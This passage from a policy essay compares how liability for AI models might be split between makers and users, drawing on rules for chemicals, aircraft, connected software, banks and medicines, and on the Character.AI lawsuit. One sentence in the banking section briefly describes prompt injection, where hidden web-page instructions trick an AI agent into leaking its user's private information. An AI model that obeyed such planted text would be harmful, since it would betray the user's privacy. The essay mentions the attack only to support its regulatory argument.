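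The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida has already applied the rule on parts to a language model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a mother sued Character.AI's maker and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with the app's chatbots. She alleged that the app's founders first built its model while working at Google, and that Google later supplied the technology and computing power the app depended on. The judge allowed her to argue that Google had made a component of the app and substantially participated in integrating it into the app.

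This early ruling took the mother's allegations as true without testing them. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* quotes Google saying it did not create the app "or any component part of it". The judge noted that Google would not count as a supplier merely because the app used technology similar to technology Google had made public.

If other courts follow this reasoning, a developer that works closely with a customer will face a greater risk of liability than one that only publishes its research. That could discourage developers and customers from sharing information that makes products safer. The risk has limits, since the judge cited an earlier case in which a company that designed car seats with a carmaker had not participated substantially enough to be liable.

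### Chemicals and aircraft

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, adopted in 2006, places duties on both makers and users. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must normally register it. At ten tonnes or more, it must also assess the substance's safety. If the substance is hazardous, the assessment must cover the expected uses and describe the conditions under which each is safe. The tonnage works much like a compute threshold for AI models, giving regulators a rough way to decide which makers must investigate safety.

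Suppose a manufacturer assesses a solvent for cleaning metal inside a sealed machine, and a garage wants to spray it by hand. The garage can ask the manufacturer to assess spraying too. Otherwise, the garage must normally do its own assessment of spraying, use the solvent only as the manufacturer described, or find another product. If the manufacturer concludes that, for health reasons, it cannot support spraying, it must explain why in writing to the garage and the European Chemicals Agency.

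Under the AI Act, by contrast, a chatbot company can exclude hiring from its product's permitted uses without telling a regulator why. A similar duty to explain would show regulators which uses developers consider dangerous and which they exclude only to avoid responsibility.

Many of the hazards of chemicals, like those of AI models, are inherent and often invisible to users. A worker may breathe a carcinogen for years before falling ill. But a solvent's toxicity is the same wherever it is used, and laboratories have standard tests for it. A model's behaviour can change with its instructions and tools, so a developer's list of assessed uses would be much less reliable than a chemical manufacturer's.

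Aviation law has even more layers. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design by issuing a type certificate, and separately certifies the factory, each finished aircraft, the airline and the pilots. Another company needs a supplemental certificate to make a major change to the design. A change is major if it could appreciably affect strength, reliability, handling or other characteristics that matter for safety, regardless of how much work it involves. By contrast, the EU's one-third rule for modified AI models uses compute as the main sign of whether a change matters.

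The Boeing 737 MAX showed both the weakness and the value of this system. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people after flight-control software reacted to a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing when it certified the design, and the pilots' manuals did not describe the software. After the second crash, regulators were able to ground the aircraft worldwide because they knew where every one was and who operated it. A regulator could stop a hosted AI model almost as quickly, but downloaded copies would be harder to stop because nobody has a register of them.

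An airliner has one main purpose, however, so its testers know what it has to do. Aviation is a good precedent for dividing duties between makers and operators, but it offers little guidance on testing a product that does tasks as different as drafting contracts and writing computer code.

### Software that connects to a network

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 is a closer match, because it covers general software such as web browsers and operating systems. It regulates the security of most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, whatever its purpose. Perault wrote in January 2025 that no single law regulates how computers are built, although the EU had just adopted the Act.

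Manufacturers must design these products securely, fix vulnerabilities, and provide security updates for at least five years unless the product has a shorter expected life. They must also check the components they use and report any vulnerability they find in one to whoever makes or maintains it. The AI Act has no equally clear duty for a vendor that finds a fault in a model.

The Act treats open-source software more lightly but does not fully exempt it. An organisation that supports open-source software without selling it, such as a non-profit foundation, can be an "open-source software steward". A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but cannot be fined under the Act. Volunteers who contribute code to other people's projects do not have these duties. A company that makes money from its own open-source product generally counts as a manufacturer.

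This approach is promising for open-weight AI because it scales duties to a developer's role and resources. But an update can fix a software vulnerability only if users install it. Someone who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards has no reason to install a version that restores them, and may already have what they need.

A separate EU law, the NIS2 Directive, places security duties on organisations that use the software, such as hospitals and energy companies. The EU therefore regulates both makers and important users. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, but most other duties do not apply until December 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well the Act works.

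### Banks and medicines

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements distinguish activity-based from entity-based rules. An activity-based rule applies to anyone who does a particular thing, such as lending to consumers. An entity-based rule applies to a firm because of its combination of activities. Taking deposits and making 20-year loans can each be safe, but a bank that funds the loans with deposits can fail if too many customers withdraw their money on the same day. Supervisors therefore require the whole bank to hold enough capital and cash.

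Ball and Ramakrishnan support their case for regulating AI companies with the example of banks, which they contrast with medicines. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, so regulators can approve one product at a time. Once a drug has left the factory, nothing its maker does will normally make it more dangerous. A failure in a bank's procedures, however, can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

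A hosted model is more like the financial product. Its developer can change it at any time, and new attacks keep appearing. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions on a web page to trick an AI agent into revealing its user's private information. A model that was safe to release in March may be unsafe by June, so it makes sense to keep supervising the developer.

An open-weight model is like the medicine in that its developer can't control the copies after release. Unlike a pill, however, a model can gain new capabilities after release, because other people can fine-tune it or connect it to new tools. Neither approving the model once nor supervising its original developer would deal with those changes.

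The contrast with medicines is also overstated. Regulators inspect drug factories, require companies to report side effects, and can order a new warning years after approval. American doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the regulator never assessed, and professional rules and malpractice law govern that choice. Medicine thus has rules on the product, the company and the user. Approval trials transfer poorly to AI. Computing and Society points out that most products have effects too diffuse for such a trial, and suggests that governments bring companies and other interested parties together to agree on standards, as railway companies did on the width of their tracks.

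Finance also shows how entity-based rules can fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, much lending moved from banks to firms with lighter supervision. Dangerous AI work could likewise move to companies below a spending threshold. Activity-based rules help close that gap. US law against lending discrimination, for example, covers lenders whether or not they are banks.

### One layer or two

| Technology | Is the hazard in the thing itself? | Can the maker foresee it? | Can the user detect it? | Can anyone recall it? | Where the rules fall |
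|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor | A little | Its own faults, not each use | Usually | Yes | Lightly on motors, more heavily on products |
| Internet protocol | Rarely | Barely | Experts can | No | Services and users |
| Video recorder | No | Kinds of use | Yes | Hardly | Users, then makers too |
| General component | Only if defective | Rarely | Often | Often | Mostly the maker of the finished product |
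| Chemical | Often | Expected uses | Often not | Unused stock | Makers and users |
| Airliner | Yes | Largely | Partly | Yes, by grounding it | Makers and operators |
| Connected software | Yes | Kinds of flaw | Rarely | Through updates | Makers and important users |
| Bank | In the firm's combined activities | Partly | Rarely | Supervisors can step in | Firms and activities |
| Medicine | Yes | Tested uses | Rarely | Yes, if unused | Makers and prescribers |
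| Hosted AI model | Partly | Kinds of misuse | Rarely | Yes | Disputed |
| Open-weight AI model | Partly | Kinds of misuse | Rarely | No | Disputed |

Most of these technologies ended up with rules on both makers and users, but the count proves little because advocates chose many of the examples to suit their arguments. The more useful pattern is that makers have heavy duties where the hazard lies in the product and users cannot easily detect it, as with aircraft and medicines. The law mostly leaves alone the makers of sound parts that become dangerous only in somebody else's design. AI models fit both cases, because the same model can have a hidden tendency to attack computers and also be a harmless part of a badly designed hiring tool.

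None of the precedents combines the main difficulties of an open-weight model, which can do many tasks, may have hazards that users cannot see, and spreads in copies that nobody can recall. Regulators of chemicals, aircraft and medicines also rely on accepted tests that took decades to develop, and AI regulators still lack such tests. Developing them would be much harder than copying the structure of those laws.
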